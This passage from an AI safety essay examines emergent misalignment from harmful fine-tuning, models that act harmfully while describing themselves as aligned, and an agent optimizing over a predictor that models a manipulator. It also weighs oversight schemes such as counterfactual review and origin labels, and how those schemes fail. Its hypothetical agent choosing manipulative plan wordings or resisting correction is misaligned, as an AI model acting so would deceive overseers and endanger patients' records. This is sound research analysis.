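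Reasoning about authors does not easily explain that last result. Someone who understood the instruction would not start acting as Hitler when given the opposite one, so the models seem to have learned partly from the wording. Inoculation left fewer such triggers when a model trained on answers it had written itself. After GPT-4.1 trained on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers, it misbehaved only under the exact training instruction, in about 12% of its answers. When it trained on another model's answers, the figure was about 22%.

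### Misbehaviour that depends on the question

Several results suggest that training does not simply replace the assistant with an evil character, since such a character should give misaligned answers whatever the subject. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user said they were bored on a road trip.

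Mixing insecure code with helpful conversations had a similar result. When 20% of the mix was insecure code, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22% of its answers were misaligned when it had to write them as Python strings. Training on good examples afterwards worked better. Wang and colleagues had found that about 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated misalignment on their tests. After 10,000 helpful examples, Dubiński and colleagues still found that 0.4% of answers were misaligned with the Python instruction, compared with 0.1% without it.

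Li and colleagues tested whether they could predict, before any harmful training, which questions would later draw harmful answers. They recorded the original model's internal state for each of 822 questions and measured its distance from the average state for the harmful training examples. After training, questions closer to those examples drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only told to be evil showed no consistent pattern, with an average correlation of −0.08 across four models, though in one of the four the correlation was as strong as it was after training.

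The direction that controlled misalignment also varied with the training data. In the open model Olmo, removing the direction associated with bad medical advice lowered the misalignment that such advice had caused from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the direction associated with insecure code raised it to 15.3%. When Li and colleagues changed the form of the examples, rewriting advice as code or code as advice, the misalignment rate fell by about half on average.

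Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. The evidence supports this, but the model could still be inferring who wrote each page, because the weights in the mixture formula, P(s | x), depend on the page. It could predict a poisoner's writing on pages about fish and an ordinary assistant's elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues call these "conditional personas". But this account is harder to test, since some set of conditional authors could fit almost any pattern of answers.

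### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

One might also expect a single malicious character to describe itself consistently. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asked each model whether it resembled a plainly aligned AI system or a plainly misaligned one. They also asked each model 350 questions, ten times each, and counted the questions that drew at least one harmful answer.

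| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky finance, extreme sports, bad medicine | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the models in the last three rows "inverted-persona" models, because they act harmfully but identify as aligned. Elsewhere in this text, "inverted persona" means a character whose values are the reverse of the intended ones, whatever it says about itself.

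The same division appeared when the models had to identify their own answers. The finance model picked its harmful answer as its own 99% of the time when shown it beside a harmless alternative. The insecure-code model did so only 14% of the time, although it recognised its harmless answers in 97% of cases. The split was weaker in Llama 3.1 70B.

A deceptive character would also do harm and claim to be good, so these results don't rule out a single character in each model. Weckauff and colleagues suggest instead that training on some datasets changes a model's behaviour without much changing how it describes itself. In a preliminary analysis, they found that the internal directions for behaviour and self-description were nearly at right angles. Under either explanation, asking a predictor whose verdicts it is giving would be a poor way to find out.

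The study also had each model predict, before or after writing an answer, how harmful an independent judge would rate it on a scale from 1 to 5. All the models predicted scores that were too high for harmless answers and too low for harmful ones, and seeing the answer helped only a little. Malicious characters might make these errors if they thought harmful advice was normal. But a model that always guessed 3 would make the same errors, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The same pattern appeared when the models rated each other's answers. The finance model's scores for harmless answers were especially inflated, often by about two points.

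### Characters that become harder to tell apart

Costa and Vicente propose that harmful training also damages a model's ability to portray different people. They had models answer a questionnaire about moral values as each of 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. The models rated 30 statements from 0 to 5, ten times for each character. The researchers compared the original models, models trained on insecure code and models trained on secure code, in four model families.

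The first metric, susceptibility, measures how much the characters' average ratings differ. It is the standard deviation of the characters' average ratings for each statement, averaged over all statements. If two characters' average ratings of a statement move from 2 and 3 to 0 and 5, the standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 2.5. The second metric, robustness, is 1 divided by the typical standard deviation of the same character's repeated ratings of the same statement. If that deviation grows from 0.1 to 0.4, robustness falls from 10 to 2.5.

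Fine-tuning on insecure code raised susceptibility by an average of 70% and lowered robustness by 75%. For GPT-4o, the share of ratings at the ends of the scale rose from 19% to 73%. Costa and Vicente interpret the higher susceptibility as a loss of nuance because so many ratings moved to the extremes, although higher susceptibility alone could mean that the model distinguishes its characters better. The fall in robustness is harder to attribute to the harmful content, since secure code also lowered it by 60%. But most unstable ratings varied by only one point after training on secure code, while variations of two or more points were more common after training on insecure code.

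To check whether the models had just become less capable, the researchers tested their general knowledge, and none of the four families lost a detectable amount of accuracy. GPT-4o also made no errors in 300 attempts at looking up numbers in a table after each kind of training, so it could still follow the questionnaire's instructions. A personality questionnaire gave similar results for GPT-4o. But the effect on susceptibility was much smaller, at 4% to 16%, after training on harmful medical, financial and sports advice with gentler settings. The two Qwen models in the main comparison also gave much less coherent open-ended answers, even after secure training, which makes their results harder to interpret.

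Most models trained on insecure code rated nearly all moral values highly, whereas the original models gave low ratings to care and fairness when they played toxic characters. This suggests that the training did not simply select a toxic character. In one of the Qwen models, the internal states for 1,000 characters also varied along fewer directions after this fine-tuning, although the difference was clear only in the last layers. Costa and Vicente think the assistant could become more malicious while all of a model's characters become cruder.

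Their questionnaire resembles an approval predictor's task because in both, the model gives numerical ratings as a particular person. A predictor with the same damage might give the overnight copy 0 on one run and 1 on the next, even though Hugh would give it 0.2 every time. The secure-code results suggest that even harmless fine-tuning could make predicted ratings less stable.

### Which rater do bad ratings imply?

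None of these experiments trained a reward model or a judge on flawed verdicts, so applying them to Hugh's file is an inference. If a predictor does ask who would have given the ratings, the answer depends on the pattern of the errors. Suppose five possible raters approve plans at these invented rates:

| Rater | Safe plans | Other dangerous plans | The contractor's dangerous plans |
|---|---|---|---|
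| Hugh, attentive | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Hugh, tired | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| The contractor's friend | 90% | 5% | 95% |
| A flatterer | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| A reversed Hugh | 5% | 95% | 95% |

The flatterer, the reversed Hugh and the contractor's friend are all equally likely to approve the contractor's dangerous plans, so those approvals don't distinguish between them. Each approval of a safe plan favours the flatterer over the reversed Hugh by 19 to 1, and each rejection of someone else's dangerous plan favours the contractor's friend over the flatterer by the same ratio. A scattered mix of approved dangerous plans and rejected safe ones suggests a tired Hugh.

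A file of real ratings should therefore rarely imply a reversed character. In the original experiment, every example was insecure, so nothing in the data was evidence against a saboteur. Hugh's file would contain many sound ratings, which a reversed Hugh could have produced only by hiding his values. The results with mixed data suggest that the predictor would more likely give Hugh's ratings on most forms and a biased rater's on forms that look like the contractor's. A general accuracy test could miss the biased ratings.

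The effect might also be weaker with real ratings because people wrote them. Wang and colleagues found that human-written training data caused broad misalignment only when the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The web documents about villains were also human-written. But reinforcement learning changed o3-mini's character through numerical rewards alone, so a predictor's character might change even if the ratings include no written comments.

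Researchers could test the inference with the contrast Betley and colleagues used. They would train two predictors on the same file, in which Hugh approves some dangerous plans, but for one predictor they would add a note to the forms for those plans saying that the hospital had told Hugh to approve them as part of a software drill. If only the predictor trained without the note became more lenient towards unrelated dangerous plans, the flawed ratings had changed its picture of the rater. The researchers would also have to test the predictors on forms with and without the note, since inoculated models can behave well until something in the prompt resembles their training.

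## What happens when an agent acts on the wrong judge's approval

A predictor that rarely predicts the wrong judge's approval can still mislead an agent every time. The agent compares many predictions and acts on the highest, so one large overestimate is enough to make it choose the wrong action.

Suppose Arthur scores 10,000 plans for moving the hospital's records, and Hugh's true approval of them never exceeds 0.90 (all the numbers in these examples are invented). The predictor is exactly right about 9,990 plans. The other ten are odd, and each comes with the kind of immaculate assessment that a manipulator would supply. Hugh would give these ten 0.10. The predictor puts 95% of the weight on a manipulator who would give them 0.99, so the weighted sum over sources is

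0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.10 ≈ 0.95

The error on each odd plan is about 0.85, but the average error over all 10,000 plans is less than 0.001. A test on 100 random plans would miss all ten odd ones about 90% of the time. Arthur still picks an odd plan, because 0.95 is higher than 0.90. If he chose at random, he would pick an odd plan one time in a thousand.

Underrating a good plan does little damage. If the predictor gave 0.10 to a plan that deserved 0.90, Arthur would choose another that was nearly as good.

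The harm also depends on how many plans Arthur scores. If he scored three plans drawn at random from the list, the chance of finding an odd one would be 0.3%. With 100 plans the chance is about 10%, and with 1,000 it is 65%. A small search is safer only if the plans are drawn at random. If the contractor suggested the three plans, all of them could be odd.

The manipulator also needs less weight when the ordinary plans are worse. If the best of them is worth 0.90, an odd plan wins only if he has at least 90% of the weight, but if the best is worth 0.60, he needs only 56%. Arthur is therefore most vulnerable to the manipulator when Hugh doesn't like any of the ordinary plans much.

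### Why ordinary inaccuracy does less harm

When an agent picks the option with the highest estimate, that option will on average be worth less than estimated, even if the predictor models the right person. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even when the estimates are unbiased. In the paper's example, quoted on the forum page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85.

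This person is disappointed but loses nothing, because the other two options were also worth zero. Random errors usually do limited harm in Arthur's case as well. Suppose a second predictor always models Hugh, but with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.02. Its average error is about 0.016, nearly 20 times the first predictor's. Over 10,000 plans, its largest overestimate would typically be about 0.08, so Arthur would usually end up with a plan that Hugh rates above 0.80, whereas the first predictor leads him to one that Hugh rates at 0.10, despite its smaller average error.

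Arthur may also write the descriptions of his plans, so he can search over wordings as well as plans. Suppose one wording in a thousand makes a plan's form look like a manipulator's work. If Arthur tries 1,000 wordings for the overnight copy, there is a 63% chance that at least one has this effect and gets the highest predicted approval. He can select that version without intending to deceive anyone, just by keeping the description that scores best, and Hugh's opinion of the overnight copy doesn't affect the choice.

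### What each wrong judge makes the agent choose

An AI reviewer, a manipulator and a reversed Hugh would lead Arthur to different plans. In this example, the AI reviewer rates faster plans higher. The manipulator is a contractor who rates every plan as Hugh would, except the one that gives the contractor a permanent login.

| Plan | Hugh | AI reviewer | Contractor | Reversed Hugh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
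| A month of parallel running | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Weekend copy with spot checks | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Overnight copy | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Overnight copy with a login for the contractor | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The next table shows which plan Arthur chooses when the predictor splits its weight between Hugh and one wrong source, with Hugh's true approval in brackets.

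| Wrong source | 40% of the weight | 60% of the weight | 95% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer | Weekend copy (0.75) | Weekend copy (0.75) | Overnight copy (0.20) |
| Contractor | Parallel running (0.90) | Parallel running (0.90) | Copy with login (0.05) |
| Reversed Hugh | Parallel running (0.90) | Copy with login (0.05) | Copy with login (0.05) |

The AI reviewer's tastes affect every rating a little. It changes Arthur's choice at the lowest weight, but he moves to a plan that Hugh still quite likes. The AI needs about 85% of the weight before Arthur chooses a plan that Hugh would reject.

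The contractor has no effect until his weight reaches about 90%, and then Arthur chooses the plan Hugh likes least. Because the contractor agrees with Hugh about everything else, testing on routine plans would not reveal the problem.

With a reversed Hugh, everything depends on whether he has more or less than half of the weight. If *h* is Hugh's approval of a plan, the reversed Hugh's approval is 1 − h, and when the reversed Hugh has weight *w* the prediction is

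(1 − w) × h + w × (1 − h) = w + (1 − 2w) × h

As long as *w* is below one half, a higher *h* still gives a higher prediction, so Arthur ranks the plans exactly as Hugh would. Above one half, the ranking reverses, and a wider search finds plans that Hugh would hate even more. The predictor would then also get Hugh's routine ratings badly wrong, so the hospital should notice the problem sooner than it would with the contractor. This assumes that the weight is the same for every plan. If the reversed Hugh appeared only on certain pages, he would be as hard to catch as the contractor.

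### When small errors add up

Arthur may make thousands of small decisions, none of which could do much harm alone. Suppose each one pushes the result away from what Hugh wants by an average of μ, with a standard deviation of σ. After *N* independent decisions, the expected total push is Nμ, but its standard deviation is only σ√N. If μ is 0.01 and σ is 0.1, both totals are 1 after 100 decisions. After 10,000 decisions, the expected push is 100 and the standard deviation is 10.

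An AI reviewer that prefers speed is biased in the same direction at every decision. If it favours a slightly shorter test at each of 200 decisions, the hospital could end up doing almost no testing, although no judge ever proposed that. A reversed Hugh is also consistently biased, and much more strongly.

To get at the records, the contractor needs an account, then wider permissions, then a gap in the access logs. The predicted ratings would favour all three steps only if the predictor modeled the same contractor at every step. If it modeled a thief at one step, a hardware salesman at the next and a rival hospital after that, their aims would mostly conflict. The predictor is more likely to keep modeling one manipulator if earlier ratings remain in its context, or if that manipulator controls the data it learned from.

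Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured whether the errors of language models lean or scatter. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose Hugh would rate a plan 0.2. If a model predicts 0.9 on every run, the error is all bias. If it instead predicts 0 on half the runs and 0.4 on the other half, its average is right and the error is all variance. The researchers call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". They ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge tests, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question.

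The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Among attempts at the same software repair, those with more actions scored about as well as those with fewer, but their failures were considerably less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and, less clearly, more scattered errors on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to copy an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards a target. As these networks were made larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned what the target was sooner than they learned to keep heading for it.

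Hägele and colleagues therefore expect the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a stable wrong goal. If they are right, Arthur might lose track of the contractor's scheme before completing it. But their main tests had well-defined right answers, and they believe the training objectives in their tasks were not meaningfully misspecified. They worry that bias would come to dominate where an objective is badly specified, because other errors shrink as models improve. A predictor fitted to the wrong person's verdicts gives Arthur such an objective, and a more capable Arthur would follow it more consistently.

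Averaging doesn't remove such a bias. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32, the variance fell in proportion to group size but the bias stayed the same. The hospital could average 32 predictions of each rating and still get 0.95 for the odd plans. Scattered errors can also cause harm, because actions are often irreversible. If Arthur accidentally deletes the allergy lists on Monday, being too cautious on Tuesday won't restore them.

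### Yudkowsky's objection and Christiano's reply

Christiano expected approval-directed agents to tolerate a lot of error. In Arbital's *Act based agents*, he pictures the possible interpretations of a user's preferences as a landscape, with the right one in the middle of a wide crater. An agent that starts anywhere in the crater will still ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, and over time these habits lead it to the right behaviour.

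In a comment below the essay, Christiano reports an objection from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. A predictor might infer from the user's ratings that people approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. But the predictor's version of the user's values, or of how he reasons about consequences, would differ from the real one. The action that scored best under this version might kill the user.

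In the hospital, the predictor might model Hugh as wanting the highest possible share of records to match between the old database and the new one. Deleting every record that doesn't match would raise that share to 100%, so the predictor would predict that he'd strongly approve.

Christiano was "not impressed by this objection." He argued that such a prediction would be plainly wrong about the human and would look "comically bad" to another human. He thought the disagreement was about how hard it is for a predictor to notice that its prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. He acknowledged that the mistake might look obvious to us only because we are humans predicting humans, but he stood by his original argument.

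Ryan Carey, another commenter, accepted the crater for actions that people ordinarily take, but argued that an agent that optimizes would still run into unforeseen extremes that could be catastrophic. The example of the 10,000 plans supports him, because Christiano could be right about 9,990 of them and Arthur would still act on one of the other ten. Christiano's point about uncertainty is a partial answer, since the predictor is uncertain about the odd plans. It gives some weight to a judge who would say 0.10 and some to a judge who would say 0.99, but Arthur receives only the average.

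Christiano's reply is much weaker when the predictor is mistaken about whose approval it is predicting. "Hugh will approve a permanent login for the contractor" is an obviously bad prediction about Hugh. But if the contractor has been filling in the forms, "this form will say 0.99" is a good prediction about the form. Christiano's question about how hard the error is to notice still matters, but answering it now requires comparing the predictions with what Hugh himself would approve.

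The crater also protects the hospital only from judges who are inside it. The AI reviewer is probably inside, because a judge who only likes speed has no reason to object when Arthur asks Hugh a question. The contractor and the reversed Hugh are outside, since either might prefer Arthur to withhold information from Hugh. An agent that started with one of them would have no tendency to move towards Hugh.

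### What it takes to predict someone who plans

In a related online discussion, the researcher Jessica Taylor paraphrased a colleague's argument about how a machine could predict human plans. Physically simulating the person would take far too much computation. It would take less to work out what the person is aiming for, then use the machine's own planning ability to find a plan that achieves it. Trusting the prediction would then require understanding how the machine plans.

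Another participant doubted this, arguing that approximate models already predict much of what people do and that a machine can learn to predict the weather without built-in weather faculties. Taylor answered that predicting two weeks of someone's thinking is different from predicting a quick reaction, because the predictor has to decide which lines of thought are worth following, and that takes planning about as good as the person's own. As an example of how this could go wrong, she said a system might be very good at planning but mediocre at identifying people's goals. It could predict well in training and then occasionally produce a skilful plan for the wrong objective. She added that she wasn't completely convinced by the argument and was trying to put it in its strongest form.

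Christiano agreed that predicting an intelligent agent probably requires something that reasons about consequences, so a proposal that "just" needs a predictor hasn't necessarily made the problem simpler. But he didn't think the designers had to get the agent's decision theory right at the start, since an agent that defers to humans can begin with a wrong one and let them correct it.

Taylor's example also applies, with little change, when a predictor models the wrong person. The predictor could model the contractor's planning very accurately and attribute the result to Hugh. But her view that a very accurate predictor would be safe and a partly accurate one dangerous doesn't hold here, because perfect accuracy about a file the contractor wrote would benefit him most.

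One reply to Taylor was that for a model with a bad theory of decisions, there is a similar model with a better one, and that examples on which the two differ would favour the better model. This could also work for a model that predicts the wrong person's ratings, but only if the file contains plans that Hugh and the contractor would rate differently, along with Hugh's real ratings. Christiano's argument from deference also depends on the model predicting the right person, since it relies on the agent deferring to Hugh.

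### An imagined judge in Arthur's head

Steven Byrnes's essay *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* gives a human example of someone who acts on the approval they predict a judge would give. Christiano proposed iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) for building approval-directed agents. Byrnes doubts that IDA would work well, but he thinks the idea of approval-directed agents may be worth saving.

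Byrnes gives the example of Alex, who takes pride in his honesty because he admires a man, also called Hugh, who prizes it. Alex could impress Hugh by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, so he is inclined to drop the idea. Byrnes concludes that a capable mind can evaluate its plans by imagining a judge's reaction, and that this can steer it away from manipulating the real judge. He adds that other considerations might outweigh the imagined disapproval.

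Byrnes takes this mechanism from Abram Demski, whose *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes agents that judge plans by their current standard of value. In a footnote, Byrnes notes that Alex is guided by what he believes his hero values, whether or not the hero does. Byrnes also says that the hero could be a cartoon character. Alex could therefore be sincere, resist every temptation to cheat, and still be wrong about whom he is pleasing.

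In the replies to Byrnes, one commenter asked what would keep imagined approval from drifting away from what is actually good, since no feedback would correct it. Byrnes answered that the essay contains no plan for making AI safe, and that he studies such cases to understand how motivation works. Another commenter suggested that people seek the approval of a whole group they identify with, and asked what would happen if an AI came to seek the approval of other copies of itself. The predicted judge would then be an AI, and its opinions could drift as the copies changed.

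Byrnes also points out that a faithful imitation of Hugh would not know what to say about a technology Hugh had never heard of. A predictor that must still give a number might give more weight to a judge who understands the proposal, and for advanced technology that judge may well be an AI. Neither Byrnes nor his commenters raise this possibility.

The protection Byrnes describes can also protect the wrong judge. Suppose Arthur considers asking Hugh to rate 100 plans by hand, which would expose the contractor. Hugh would give this proposal 0.90 and the contractor would give it 0.01. With 95% of the weight on the contractor, the predicted approval is about 0.05, so Arthur drops the proposal, just as Alex drops the trick. But the weights depend on the page. If only the ten odd forms lead the predictor to give the contractor much weight, it will rate a plain request for a check almost entirely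 as Hugh would, and Arthur will carry out the request. If the contractor had written most of the file, the predictor would give him much weight on ordinary pages too, and Arthur would resist correction.

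## Ways to keep the prediction on the intended person

### Labels of origin

The hospital could label every verdict in its file with a date, the address of the form and the name of whoever filled it in. Hubinger and colleagues suggest something similar for a language model's whole training set, with developers inserting markers at random points in each text to give its date and web address. A user could then have the model fill in a blank marker to see what source it predicts for a page.

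In the hospital, an engineer could leave the author field blank after a review and read the probabilities the predictor gives to Hugh, the review tool and everyone else. This would reveal more about whom the predictor is modeling than a predicted rating does. But the predictor estimates what the field will contain, so if a contractor always signs as Hugh, it would attribute the contractor's reviews to Hugh.

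How much a label helps depends on how often it is false. In the example of the forty-page assessment of the overnight copy, suppose that all of Hugh's genuine reviews carry a label with his name, and that one in 1,000 AI reviews carries it by mistake (these numbers are invented, as in the earlier example).

| Label on the page | Hugh | AI | Manipulator | Predicted approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
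| None | 0.5% | 49.5% | 50% | 0.79 |
| Manipulator can always copy it | 1% | 0.1% | 99% | 0.98 |
| Manipulator can copy it once in 1,000 times | 83% | 8% | 8% | 0.22 |

A label that the manipulator can always copy makes the prediction worse, because it rules out the honest AI and leaves the manipulator with almost all the weight.

Hubinger and colleagues therefore want developers to commit, as visibly as they can, to using only genuine labels in training. They think an invented label in a later prompt should do no harm, as long as the model has learned to predict its training data and not any text that resembles it. The hospital needs them to be right about this, because it asks for verdicts that Hugh hasn't given, so every label in its prompts is invented.

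A digital signature is much harder to copy than a name. The hospital's software could check the signature before adding a verdict to the training file, which would stop a contractor who had borrowed Hugh's login but didn't have his signing key. The check wouldn't stop a contractor who persuaded Hugh to sign. It also protects only the training file, because a verdict that Hugh never gave, such as one the model predicts, has no genuine signature.

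An informal test by Hubinger and colleagues suggests that labels can affect a model erratically. They asked text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. But it sometimes rejected an article dated 2050 and accepted the same one dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York dated July.

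### Removing text by AIs

Developers could remove AI-written text from the training data instead of labelling it. Hubinger and colleagues hope that a model trained on the remaining text would learn that its camera never records an AI's output, even though the text often mentions AIs. But if some AI-written text gets through the filter, the rule "never predict an AI" no longer fits the training data, and the model is unlikely to learn it.

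Their more serious objection is that a person can pass on an AI's words. A filter for AI prose would keep the review tool's advice if Hugh had rewritten it in his own style, and only one of the three leading models Desai and colleagues tested reliably detected such borrowing. A stricter filter could remove every verdict Hugh gave after seeing the tool's advice, but the hospital would have to know when he had seen it.

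### Text from before capable AI

Developers could also train the model only on text written before AIs could write well. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this lowers the prior probability of a powerful hostile AI to what it would have been then. Training on recent text and then prompting the model about the past is less reliable. A model trained on data up to 2022 has plenty of evidence that no nuclear war happened in 2020, so it might treat a prompt describing one as fiction or as a sign that somebody has manipulated the record. Even a model trained only on old text might infer from its own existence that powerful predictors have been built.

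Researchers have since trained models on dated text, mainly to study how language models generalize. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They mention Ranke-4B, Mr. Chatterbox and Machina Mirabilis as similar projects.

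It is hard to keep later text out of the training data. Talkie's developers used a classifier to remove documents with anachronisms, but the model could still name Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws. It also had some information about the Second World War and the division of Germany. Such facts can get in through misdated documents, or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books. A hospital that kept only its old review forms would face the same problem if someone had later added comments to them.

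Post-training introduced a modern influence more directly. Levine and colleagues first taught talkie to answer requests using etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works. They then trained it further with Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging its answers, which raised the judge's average rating for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A last round used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers acknowledge that AI feedback inevitably makes the model less true to its period. After this training, an earlier, smaller version wrote in numbered lists like those in modern web articles. If the hospital trained an approval predictor this way, an AI's judgments would shape it in the final stage, even if its original text were clean. Levine and colleagues hope to use models trained on old text as the judges in future.

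Training on old text also makes a model less capable. A "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design and amount of training computation, did better on average, although the gap roughly halved when the researchers removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. Errors in the scanned text were part of the problem. In controlled tests, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

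When models trained on pre-1931 text were shown examples of Python code, the only new programs they got right were one line long or small changes to the examples. Such a model could hardly predict what Hugh thinks about copying a database. A cutoff at the end of 2021 would be more practical, because it would keep text about databases and exclude nearly all AI-written text. But it would also keep decades of fiction about hostile machines, which a model could use to imagine an AI author. No cutoff would exclude text about dishonest contractors, because people wrote about them long before computers existed.

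### Asking for no more than a person could give

The forty-page assessment was evidence against Hugh being the author because he could hardly have written it. Suppose the prompt had instead called for a review he might write in an afternoon, and that one in ten human reviews and one in ten AI reviews looked like that. Even if a manipulator would always produce such a review, the predictor would still put about 99% of the weight on Hugh.

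Hubinger and colleagues propose deciding how much to ask of a model by listing prompts from the most ordinary to the least likely, measuring how much the output improves at each step, and stopping when it no longer improves. Asking for more than the model can do makes it more likely to predict an AI author but doesn't improve the output. For an approval predictor, the measure of quality would be agreement with ratings Hugh gave after careful thought, so the hospital would need some of those ratings.

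Hubinger and colleagues hope that careful prompts can safely draw out work as good as the best that any group of people could produce, but they don't expect the method to go further. A plan that no person could understand would be beyond this limit. Hugh, the overseer, might honestly respond to such a plan with "I can't judge this", and if he can give that answer on the form, the predictor doesn't have to model a cleverer judge.

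They also considered asking the model what prompts to use. Human researchers are more likely to make progress on that question than to solve the whole alignment problem, so a good answer is weaker evidence of an AI author than a full solution would be. But the user still has to know whose answer the model is predicting. They also considered accepting that the author may be hostile and requesting only output that a program can check, such as a formal proof. They are pessimistic about this because almost nothing people want from a powerful AI can be checked that way. In the hospital example, a program could verify that two databases hold the same number of records, whoever proposed the copy, but not that Hugh would approve of the plan.

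### Many short predictions

Hubinger and colleagues suggest dividing a long piece of work into parts that a person could plausibly finish in a short time, and predicting each part separately. If each run has an independent chance *p* of predicting a deceptive AI, they expect about one such prediction in every 1/*p* runs. If *p* is one in 1,000, a thousand runs would include one on average, with a 63% chance of at least one.

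Dividing a long prediction into shorter ones reduces the total risk only if the risk per prediction falls faster than the number of predictions rises. Suppose a single prediction of a year's research has a 6% chance of modeling an agent other than the intended person. If twelve one-month predictions each had a 0.1% chance, their combined risk would be 1.2%, but at 0.5% each it would be 5.8%. Shorter predictions may reduce the total risk because a month's work appearing in a month is less surprising, and hostile AIs have less time to come into existence.

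The parts also have to stay separate, so that no prompt contains the model's earlier output. The hospital could ask in separate prompts how Hugh would rate the overnight copy on downtime, the safety of the allergy lists and access rights. A person or a fixed rule would then combine the answers.

Hubinger and colleagues also mention running similar predictions several times and taking the majority answer. If each of three independent runs has a 10% chance of using the wrong source, the chance that at least two do is 2.8%. But voting makes errors more likely when the wrong source is the more probable one. On the odd plans that misled Arthur, the manipulator had 95% of the weight, so he would win a vote of three more than 99% of the time. Voting is also safe only if a single hostile answer does no harm by itself, and Hubinger and colleagues warn that a predicted superintelligence might try to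 hack the computer it runs on.

### Fresh verdicts from the overseer

So far, the predictor has had to infer Hugh from old records or a description. In Christiano's counterfactual oversight, it predicts a verdict that the human might actually give. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a system that flips a biased coin whenever it needs a human's judgement, with a small chance of heads, say 0.001%. On heads, the system consults the human, who may take much longer to answer than the system takes to act. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor estimates what the human would say if it came up heads, and the system acts on that estimate.

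Out of a million decisions a day, Hugh would review about ten, and he could spend an hour on each. Christiano would not reduce the probability of review to zero, because the overseer needs practice and the predictor needs some direct evidence about him. A capable predictor may not need much evidence. For example, someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to a plan that involved dropping them.

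The procedure helps with wrong sources because the hospital can train the predictor on these fresh verdicts, collected under conditions it controls, and discard the file, which may contain entries written by the review tool and the contractor. A predictor that could tell which forms would go to Hugh might learn to predict him on those forms and someone else on the rest. The random choice, made after the system has reached its decision, prevents this. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, quotes Christiano's argument that if the learner can't predict the choice, the training cases can't differ noticeably from the others.

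Dai adds that the human must give the verdict without influence from the prediction. If Hugh saw a predicted rating of 0.95 before he typed his own, he might enter 0.9 without much thought, and the prediction would help make itself true. The hospital should therefore hide the prediction until he has entered his rating. Dai also expects the predictor to keep learning so it can adjust when conditions change, although it might behave badly in the meantime.

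Several problems remain on Dai's list. A hostile agent might take control of the training signal, and a predictor that foresaw this could start serving that agent before it took control. An approximate prediction of a person might instead describe "a human-like agent with non-human values". The simulators might also interfere with a predictor's data.

Dai had argued that a predictor couldn't cheat if a simple, secure program compared its output with the human's answer. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, objected in the comments that the answer comes from a physical system, which a capable predictor might find ways to influence. Christiano answered that the usual training method, gradient descent, doesn't optimize for such interference, so the question is what the trained system ends up aiming for. Dai then concluded that a safe predictor would have to act as though it had no influence over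 the human's answer, even if it did, and that building one was harder than he had thought.

Arbital makes only modest claims about the method's security. Even with random reviews, a system that wanted to cut the human out would have many ways to do it. But if the predictor is strong, the reviews provide a way to trace failures, because any failure is then either a mistake by the predictor or one that would also have happened with the human in charge.

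### Checking the plan that was chosen

Random checks measure a predictor's average accuracy, but Arthur acts on the predictor's most extreme predictions. If ten of 10,000 plans are odd, a random check of 200 has about an 18% chance of including at least one of them. If plans are checked at Christiano's example rate of 0.001%, the chance that Hugh sees any of the ten is about 0.01%. If Hugh instead checks the plan Arthur has chosen, he sees an odd one immediately, because Arthur's search has already picked it out.

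That one check also provides strong evidence. Suppose the predictor gives the manipulator 95% of the weight on the odd form, and the manipulator would approve the plan 99% of the time, while Hugh would approve it 10% of the time. If Hugh rejects the plan and the predictor updates by Bayes' rule, the manipulator's weight on similar forms falls to about 17%, and predicted approval falls from 0.95 to about 0.25. Even if the other odd plans looked too different for the predictor to learn anything about them, Arthur would reach a sound plan after at most ten rejections.

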